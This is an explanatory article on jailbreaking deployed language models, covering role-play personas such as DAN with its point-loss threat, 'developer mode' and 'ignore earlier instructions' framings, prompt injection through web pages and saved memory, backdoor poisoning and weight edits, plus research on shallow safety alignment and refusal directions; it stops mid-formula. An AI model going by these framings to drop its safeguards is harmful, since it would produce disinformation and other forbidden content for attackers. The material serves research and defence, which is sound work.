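# Jailbreaking deployed language models through role-play, reformulation and chained instructions, and the reuse of the results as disinformation

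## Safety training, refusals and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a deployed language model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to turn down certain requests, like those for weapon-building instructions. Users and researchers keep finding ways to word a request so that the model complies anyway, and some of the oldest ways need only an ordinary chat window. Anyone can copy the resulting text and publish it elsewhere, so jailbreaks are a possible source of disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive.

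In an invented example, a developer has trained a chatbot not to write false news about public health emergencies. A user asks it for a news report saying that the tap water in the town of Tarnwick is poisoned. The water is safe, and the chatbot declines.

### How a chatbot produces text, and why it declines

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software splits the text so far into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. From these, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "The tap water in Tarnwick is", a model might give a high probability to "safe" and a very low one to "poisoned". Chatbots commonly choose the next token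 at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same request can get different replies.

A language model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next word: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest request. Its weights, which are numbers set by training, determine how it turns that context into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then refines the model, partly with further examples of the desired behaviour and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

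Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse. Before it, a model asked for the Tarnwick report might start writing it. Afterwards, the most likely continuation is a refusal such as "I can't help with that". Refusal is therefore a learned tendency in how the model continues a text. In the use phase, when people send requests to the finished model, its weights stay the same and only the context changes.

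Developers write down what they want the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, the Model Spec, which contains hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and defaults that they can. OpenAI's rules take priority over a business customer's instructions, which take priority over a user's. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the document, partly because no training process can cover every situation that arises in use.

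A chatbot product contains more than the model. The operator usually places a system prompt ahead of the user's messages, with instructions about tone, task and limits. The operator may also run a guard classifier, a separate model that can block requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security) sorts defences by where they act: input filters, the system prompt, training that changes the weights, intervention while the model is writing, and output filters. A user who gets a refusal about Tarnwick often cannot tell which of these defences produced it.

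### Three conditions and some hard cases

A changed request counts as a jailbreak only if it obtains content that the model's rules forbid and that the model refuses to provide when asked plainly. Xu and colleagues express much the same idea formally. Let P be a harmful request that the safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to P, and the model returns a reply R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true, meaning that the reply fulfils the aim of the original request. The judge compares the reply with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have made the request look like something else.

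Other definitions are looser. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a jailbreak an attack by the system's own user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise refers to prompts "designed to bypass safeguards". Both define a jailbreak by its purpose, so a failed attempt would still count. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, include output filters among the things a jailbreak gets around, which extends the term from the model to the whole product. The three conditions are easier to test, but some cases are hard to classify with them.

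If the chatbot had written the Tarnwick report at the first plain request, the user would have obtained forbidden content through a gap in the safety training, without a jailbreak. Such gaps are common in tests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). By the study's strictest written criteria, Vicuna-7B answered 24% of the requests at the first attempt, while Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B answered none.

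Then they sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 a hundred times. For half of the requests, at least one of the hundred replies counted as harmful; the figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand. So a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 90 tries, this is about 60%. Asking for the report ninety times in the same words doesn't change the input, so it doesn't meet the definition of a jailbreak. But a report obtained this way is as usable as any other.

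A novelist asks for a scene in which a villain spreads a rumour that the town's water is poisoned. No sensible rule forbids this, so if an overcautious model refuses and the novelist rewords the request, the rewording is not a jailbreak. The case is harder if the scene includes the full text of the villain's forged newspaper article, with a headline and quoted officials, because that article would be the Tarnwick report if it were taken out of the chapter. The novelist's intentions cannot settle the matter, since OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on the current interaction, which rarely shows what the user will do with the text. A workable test has to be whether a reader who saw the passage alone would take it for news.

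Models also produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. For example, a resident asks whether the water in Tarnwick is safe, and the chatbot wrongly answers that it is contaminated. This is a hallucination, inaccurate output presented as fact. There was no refusal to get around and no attempt to deceive, so it is neither a jailbreak nor disinformation, although someone could later spread it knowing it is false.

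Hallucination can also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. If a user asks for a weapon recipe and the jailbroken model invents one, the attack has arguably failed. The Tarnwick report is different because the user asked for false content, so invented details fulfil the request.

A model may open its reply with "I can't write false news" and then write three paragraphs of it. Researchers score such replies differently. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) counts detailed harmful content as a success even after a short disclaimer, and counts a bare promise to help as a failure. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires more than a promise, since the reply must contain malicious content that meaningfully advances the harm. The main scoring rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) classes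 a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 30 listed phrases, so the three paragraphs of false news would not count as a success. Judging the content is the better approach here, because the user can delete the opening sentence.

### Attack success rate

These scoring choices affect the number that most studies report, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as having produced the forbidden content. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The definition of an "attempt" also varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts goals rather than individual tries, so one success in many tries can mark a goal as reached.

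The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on their three models and scored the replies in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. A phrase list, which counts any reply without a stock refusal as a success, gave this attack 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), the most of the eight. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 4 out of 150 (2.7%), the fewest. When the researchers read the final Vicuna replies, they found that 31 of 50 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

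A judge can give misleading results even when it is fairly accurate overall. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes the judge identifies, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the rate it reports will be, on average, tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

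The number of attempts allowed matters about as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method had scored 89% and its rival 31%, and found that the higher-scoring method could choose from 392 replies per request while its rival had only one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the gap means little, but the comparison casts doubt on how clever many published attacks are.

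A success rate also depends on the set of requests. The same 160 requests were supposed to break providers' usage rules, but they included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. An answer to a permitted question is not a jailbreak, even if the judge scores it as one. A success rate means very little without details of the judge, the number of tries and the requests, and rates from different papers are mostly not comparable.

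### Attacks that work by other means

Two surveys from 2025 sort attacks by when they act. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, separate attacks at the training stage, which tamper with the training data or the weights, from attacks at the inference stage, which generally need only crafted input. ("Inference" means running a finished model, so this stage corresponds to the use phase.) Xu and Parhi make the same distinction. Mao and colleagues use the word "jailbreak" for attacks at both stages. The three conditions limit it to the use phase and exclude several other ways to get forbidden text.

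Training-data poisoning plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen set of examples, can remove refusals if the attacker has the weights or can pay for the developer's training service. Abliteration directly edits the weights of an open-weight model to remove its tendency to refuse, and anyone who has the edited model needs no jailbreak. Backdoors are harder to classify. NIST describes poisoned data that teach a model to drop its restrictions whenever a certain word or phrase appears. The attacker types this trigger while using the model, but it works only because of the poisoned training data, so a backdoor belongs with the training-stage attacks.

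Prompt injection also happens in the use phase, and people often confuse it with jailbreaking. In its indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists web pages, emails and documents as typical hiding places. The attack is possible because, as NIST explains, instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. For example, a web page about Tarnwick could contain a line telling any chatbot that summarises it to recommend a certain brand of bottled water. The victim is then the user who asked for the summary, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

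Prompt injection can also be direct, with the user's own message overriding the operator's system prompt, and a single such message can be both an injection and a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, separate the two by what the attacker has to overcome. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an operator or user. For example, making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks no safety rule, whereas using role-play to extract forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that a system secure against jailbreaks may remain open to direct injection.

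Some true jailbreaks require programming and computing power, such as those that search automatically for strings of characters that suppress a refusal. Four classes need only a chat window, though other authors classify jailbreaks differently. In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character or system said not to be bound by the model's rules. Indirect reformulation rewords a refused request to keep its aim but remove the words or form that give it away. Mixed instructions combine legitimate and forbidden tasks in one request, so that the model will carry out the forbidden tasks along with the legitimate ones. Chained instructions use a sequence of steps, sometimes contradictory, to reach a forbidden result that is not explicit in any single step.

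## How a prompt changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

All four classes of jailbreak change only the text that the model reads. A user at a chat window cannot alter the model itself, yet a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. The explanation rests on four premises:

1. The software draws each reply y at random from a probability distribution p(y | x; w), where x is the context and w stands for the weights.
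2. In the use phase, a user controls part of x and none of w.
3. Safety training makes refusal likely for some contexts but not for all.
4. Some of the contexts in which refusal is unlikely still lead to the forbidden content.

If all four hold, a user can obtain forbidden content by changing x while w stays the same.

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it: p(y | x; w) = p(y₁ | x; w) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; w) × …. The opening words of a reply therefore affect the probability of every later token.

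*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes an attacker who types into a chat interface and can adapt each attempt to the replies so far, but cannot see the weights, edit the system prompt or rewrite the conversation's history. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers and others, makes much the same assumptions.

Chatbots refuse only some requests, partly by design, since one that refused everything would be useless. They have to learn which requests to refuse from a limited number of examples, and training that makes them too strict leads them to refuse harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The success rate of 2,000 adversarial requests fell from 59.1% to 3.4%, but the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that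 look harmful rose from 0.4% to 31.6%.

The fourth premise depends on evidence. A question about baking bread is also unlikely to be refused, but it won't produce a false report about Tarnwick's water. Wei and colleagues took 32 requests from the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic and tried 28 attacks on each. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Both models date from 2023, so the result shows that such contexts existed then, but not how often attacks succeed today. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite two later cases, from 2025 and early 2026, in which intruders used role-play or persistent reframing to get past the refusals of deployed models.

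### The Tarnwick request in numbers

Suppose the chatbot can open its reply to the Tarnwick request in only two ways, "refuse" and "comply". The model calculates a score for each opening, r and c, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(refuse) = eʳ / (eʳ + eᶜ)

Suppose the plain request gives refusal a score of 4 and compliance a score of 0. The probability of refusal is then 54.6 / 55.6, or about 0.98. When the user reframes the request, the scores become 0.5 and 2, and the probability of refusal falls to 1.65 / 9.04, or about 0.18. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, which has moved from 4 to −1.5. The odds have gone from about 55 to 1 in favour of refusal to about 4.5 to 1 against it.

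A simple model shows how the same weights can produce both refusal and compliance. Let a be 1 if the context has the features that safety training tied to refusal, and 0 if it doesn't. Let the gap in favour of refusal be 5.5a − 1.5, where 5.5 and −1.5 are the weights. The plain request has a = 1 and a gap of 4, while the reframed request has a = 0 and a gap of −1.5. A real model does the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

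A user could get a similar result by repeating the plain request, but more slowly. At a refusal rate of 0.98, the user would need nearly 40 identical tries for an even chance of one "comply" opening, while the reframed request gets one on the first try about four times in five. The operator can also lower the refusal rate by changing a sampling setting. Dividing both scores by 2, which makes the output more varied, drops refusal of the plain request to 0.88 even though x and w stay the same. Ordinary chat users usually can't adjust that setting.

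*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified block of a language model, adding text to the context has exactly the same effect on the output as leaving the text out and changing a weight matrix. This seems to count against the view that a prompt changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed. For an example with single numbers, suppose the weight is 2 and the part of the block that reads the context outputs 3 without the extra text and 4.5 with it. With the text, the result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the text, a weight of 3 would give the same result, 3 × 3 = 9, so the text has the same effect as temporarily increasing the weight by 1.

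Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never makes this change. The equivalent update also depends on the context and on the token the model is processing, so it disappears when the text is removed. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does correct the possible misreading that a prompt has only a superficial effect if the weights are fixed. A prompt can alter the output in ways that would otherwise require editing the model.

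### How long the effect lasts and whom it reaches

If a jailbreak changes only the context, its effect on the model should end when the text leaves the context, and other users' conversations should be unaffected. The weights should show no trace of it afterwards. Deleting the conversation won't remove the weakness the jailbreak exploited, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter.

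Unlike a jailbreak prompt, an attack on the weights changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses the altered copy, in every conversation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) nearly eliminated refusal in open chat models with one simple edit to the weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Comparing the altered file with the original would expose the change. A jailbreak leaves the file unchanged, so the only evidence would be in the operator's logs. The weakness that a jailbreak exploits is still in the weights, however, and researchers can learn a good deal about it by studying the model's internals.

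Some assistants save notes from one session and load them into later ones, so a prompt's effect can outlast the conversation. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. It counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 multi-session tasks. Malicious instructions stored in one session could influence later ones in all five systems, though the effects varied widely.

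These are cases of prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. Neither study measured whether a jailbreak can persist this way, but the route would be the same, because a stored note is text that the software puts back into the context. The weights stay fixed, and the effect lasts as long as the context does, which can be months with saved memory.

A prompt can affect other people through a shared chatbot. On some services, anyone can write instructions for a chatbot and share it, and those instructions become part of the context for everyone who opens it. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the position of a text matters. When they sent one popular role-play text to GPT-4 as a user's message, it got forbidden content for none of the 32 requests, but when they used it as the system prompt, it did so for 53% of them. A current service may screen shared instructions, and a newer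 model may treat them differently. Still, other users' sessions are unaffected only if they share no context with the attacker.

The premise that users do not influence the weights w is weakest where developers train on conversations. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions and releases new weights as often as every five hours. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a similar method, in which a small model adapted to three user preferences, one after another, over 1,500 interactions.

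An attacker could exploit this kind of training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote replies up or down. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on the votes. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 1,000 rated replies and ordinary users supplied 10,000. Given a true and a false statement about financial news, the trained model preferred the false one 73% of the time, compared with 32% without the attacker's votes. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

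A tenth of the volume of ordinary feedback is a lot for one person to supply on a popular service, and choosing between two statements is an easier test than writing freely. The attack also planted false facts and did not remove refusals. But it shows that a conversation can change the weights, and so the answers other users get, if the developer trains on unfiltered feedback.

Jailbreak output can also reach a model's weights more slowly, through published text. If someone posts the Tarnwick report and a developer later collects the page for pre-training, a new model may learn from it that the water is poisoned. One page among billions probably has little influence, and the model would learn the claim without the trick that produced it. Posted transcripts of jailbreaks could teach a new model the trick, but a developer could also use them as examples of what to refuse. In all these cases,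 the fixed-weights argument still applies between updates, with w standing for the weights of one version of a model.

An operator can also repair a model's behaviour without changing its stored weights, either by rewriting the system prompt, which changes the input x, or by intervening in the model's internal calculations as it writes. Retraining mainly fixes what it covers. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, though other attacks still worked. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing.

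### Why refusal has gaps

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a reworded request might score differently from a plain request for the same thing. Researchers still use their terms for these causes.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A user can word a request so that refusing would mean breaking an innocent-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing one element at a time. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the harmful requests when told to begin its reply with a particular enthusiastic sentence, and with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting instead. It complied with 25% when given rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with 0% when those rules were reversed. The test used only 32 requests, so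 the first difference is seven requests against two, but compliance was higher with the attack wording in both comparisons.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues showed this with an encoding that turns ordinary sentences into strings of letters and digits. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests and gave forbidden content for 3% of them. GPT-4 could understand them and gave forbidden content for 34%.

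The encoding result shows that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model safer, because each new skill gives users another way to make a harmful request. Wei and colleagues argued that scale would not remove competing objectives either. The training method behind models like GPT-4 penalises the model for moving too far from its pre-trained behaviour, which builds in a trade-off between safety and plausible continuation. However, the researchers had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect.

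*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes both causes and uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that fail separately might succeed in combination. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2025) classifies 50 jailbreak techniques and applies mismatched generalisation to those that disguise a request's surface form.

In the Tarnwick example, competing objectives would mainly raise the score for "comply", from 0 to 2. Mismatched generalisation would mainly lower the score for "refuse", from 4 to 0.5. Since the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, nobody can tell from the replies alone which mechanism was responsible.

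Neither explanation accounts for why a model that has begun to comply keeps going once the text is plainly a false news report. It could still stop after a sentence, but Qi and colleagues found that models in 2024 rarely did. They called the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply.

In a test with 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when its replies were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the harmful share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned in pre-training how a refusal usually continues, so safety training needed to supply little more than the opening.

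When Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. A chat user usually can't write the start of the model's reply, and can only make a compliant opening more likely through the prompt.

Depth matters because a model that has begun to comply can still break off. If it finished the Tarnwick report 95% of the time after beginning to comply, the reframed request would yield a report with probability 0.82 × 0.95, or about 0.78. If it finished only 30% of the time, the probability would be about 0.25, even though the prompt had been just as effective at the start.

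Qi and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally begin by answering the harmful question, so the model isn't trained on replies that start to answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. In the usual form of training on examples, the training signal for a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the signal is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the next word may have a probability of 0.95, and the signal is only 0.05. Nearly all the learning therefore happens at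 the start of the refusal. The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In two Llama models without safety training, the probabilities rose after the first few tokens but stayed well short of certainty, so the effect in practice is weaker than in the theorem.

They also revised the diagnosis. A model tends to continue whatever it has started at any point in a reply, so a longer safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe ending. They argue that a model has to learn to break off a harmful passage wherever one begins. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow, either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training order that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

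Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu applied the idea to disinformation in an article that Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, republished in October 2025. A commercial model refused their plain request for disinformation about Australian political parties, but complied when they presented the same request as a simulation and gave the model the role of a marketer. They took this as confirmation that safety training is only a few words deep. The test shows only that a new framing can change the opening of the response, which competing objectives or mismatched generalisation would explain. Shallow alignment explains why the model kept complying after that opening. They also wrote that the model isn't truly aware of what is harmful, but work on the internals of open-weight models gives reason to doubt that.

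### Signals of harm and refusal inside the model

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a direction, and researchers can measure how strongly a new request activates it. They can also add or remove the direction while the model runs to test whether it affects the output.

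Arditi and colleagues found a single direction of this kind that controlled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. At the last token of the user's request, the internal numbers grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while at the last token of the whole input, just before the reply, they grouped requests by whether the model was going to refuse.

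To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues then gave the model harmless requests and asked it whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though that direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed high.

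Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals under three kinds of attack, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. A persona attack left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal, which looks like competing objectives, with another objective overriding refusal. An attack that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals, which looks like mismatched generalisation. An attack that reworded the request is harder to classify. It suppressed the harm signal and left the refusal signal active, but the model still complied, so the refusal direction can't be the whole mechanism.

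In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals came back strongly once the model was writing the harmful reply, but by then the reply's opening had already determined its direction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal evidence of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. These findings refine the account of shallow alignment by suggesting that, at least in these models, the information needed to stop is often present in the middle of a reply, but training has not connected it firmly enough to stopping.

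In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the open-weight model OLMo-3 formed its internal patterns for moral content during pre-training and kept them through later training, while its refusal direction came largely from post-training. Swapping internal states between 42 matched pairs of requests suggested that refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, and that about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral patterns. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals but left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. If refusal depends on such a narrow signal, a prompt that changes the signal can prevent refusal without changing much else. However, the causal test covered only OLMo-3, and refusal in Llama appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

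Refusal also tends to be concentrated in a few parts of a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem summarise studies in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour, and another in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. They also compared three training methods on three models. Training on worked reasoning about why a request is harmful spread the refusal signal more evenly across the layers of two of the models, but models given preference training resisted attacks better. No method spread refusal widely while also preserving full general ability and allowing small edits to correct safety behaviour.

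Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate the fixed-weights argument, because their reasoning becomes part of the text that determines the reply. The user controls only the request, but the request shapes the reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning of one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, could lead it either to refuse or to comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal numbers how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimated likelihood of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought attack success below 10%, so the drop had a specific and removable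 cause.

Longer reasoning may also make a model easier to disrupt by changing the prompt. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), altering the prompts lowered a model's score by 6.67 points without reasoning, by 9.16 points with a reasoning length of 2,048 and by 12.51 points at 4,096. Yin and colleagues' better-aligned models suggest that this effect depends more on training than on reasoning itself. Almost all the evidence about models' internal states comes from open-weight models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, in which outsiders normally cannot measure these states.

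## Role-play and personas

In a role-play jailbreak, the user can keep the request the same and only change the supposed speaker to one said to be free of the model's rules. To get the Tarnwick report, a user might ask the chatbot to answer as a second AI with no restrictions, claim that it has a developer mode in which its rules are off, ask it to write as a tabloid reporter, or set up a story in which a character writes the report. The reporter role fits the definition only loosely, because the user doesn't claim that reporters are exempt from the chatbot's rules, but implies that the norms of the job apply instead.

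### DAN

The best-known alter ego is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", but a similar trick appeared slightly earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 4 December the programmer Simon Willison had described on his blog how to get forbidden answers by asking about an "opposites world". He had already seen people call this "jailbreaking".

Later that month a 22-year-old student, who gave only the name Walker, posted the DAN prompt on Reddit. In it, he asked ChatGPT to pretend to be an AI that had escaped the usual limits. Walker told Business Insider that he wanted a neutral character, unlike the "evil" versions other users were making, and that the restrictions were also blocking content that probably should have been allowed.

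According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, but the company declined to comment. OpenAI was updating the model weekly at the time, and the same prompt can get different replies by chance, so users could not tell what had changed. They reworded the prompt and posted new versions as DAN 2.0, 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, from February 2023, added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points and lost some whenever it dropped the character. At zero it would supposedly cease to exist. Many users reported that this threat worked, although they had no way to carry it out.

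In April, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and professors who tinkered with such prompts. The website Jailbreak Chat collected them. One of its prompts had the chatbot play an "evil confidant" before the user asked how to pick a lock.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Users or sites had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, so jailbreaking was largely the work of amateurs.

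The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. The earliest and most widespread family contained the original DAN prompt and its close variants, which mostly repeat that DAN need not follow the rules. The next family added a claimed developer mode, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a demand to make up missing facts. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the first. Other families built a fictional world or created two characters, one of whom always contradicted the other.

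To measure the effect, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, and checked that the questions were relevant. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried every combination of prompt and question five times. On three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the shares of questions answered were as follows:

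| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The study's 95% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is for the best five of the 55 prompts, not for DAN in general. The first column also shows that many of the questions needed no jailbreak. In March, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the plain questions on political lobbying, and the jailbreak prompts lowered this to 89.6%. On fraud, the prompts raised the rate from 0.7% to 63.2%. Only results like the one for fraud provide much evidence of how well role-play works.

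In November, the average jailbreak prompt succeeded less often than asking the question directly. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which seems to have been triggered by the prompt's wording rather than the harm in the question. Random typing errors in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% back to 85.7%.

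Developers now train and test against known jailbreaks more systematically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused at high rates, even though half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI tested it without the guard classifiers used in the finished product. An old DAN prompt is therefore unlikely to work on such a model. This evidence is indirect for the Tarnwick report, because the prompts covered biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, not disinformation.

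### Why a character answers what the assistant refuses

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. Training and the system prompt establish the part of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would. The user's messages then add to the part or overwrite it, so it can change during the conversation.

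A user might ask a chatbot to play a reporter at a newspaper that prints anything. The model has learned how such a character talks from pre-training on novels, scripts and interviews, and later training has taught it to follow instructions, including an instruction to stay in character. Its most likely next words are therefore a headline, for example about poisoned water. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" becomes less likely because it would break the role. After the model writes the headline, it is likely to continue with the rest of the report.

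The threat in DAN 5.0 fits this account. The prompt sets up a story in which the character is penalized for refusing. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told The Washington Post that the model was producing a plausible response to a death threat, which was to act afraid and comply.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on one character but keeps open every character that fits the text so far. Their idea can be written as a formula. If p(c | x) is the weight on character c in context x, then

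p(refuse | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(refuse | x, c),

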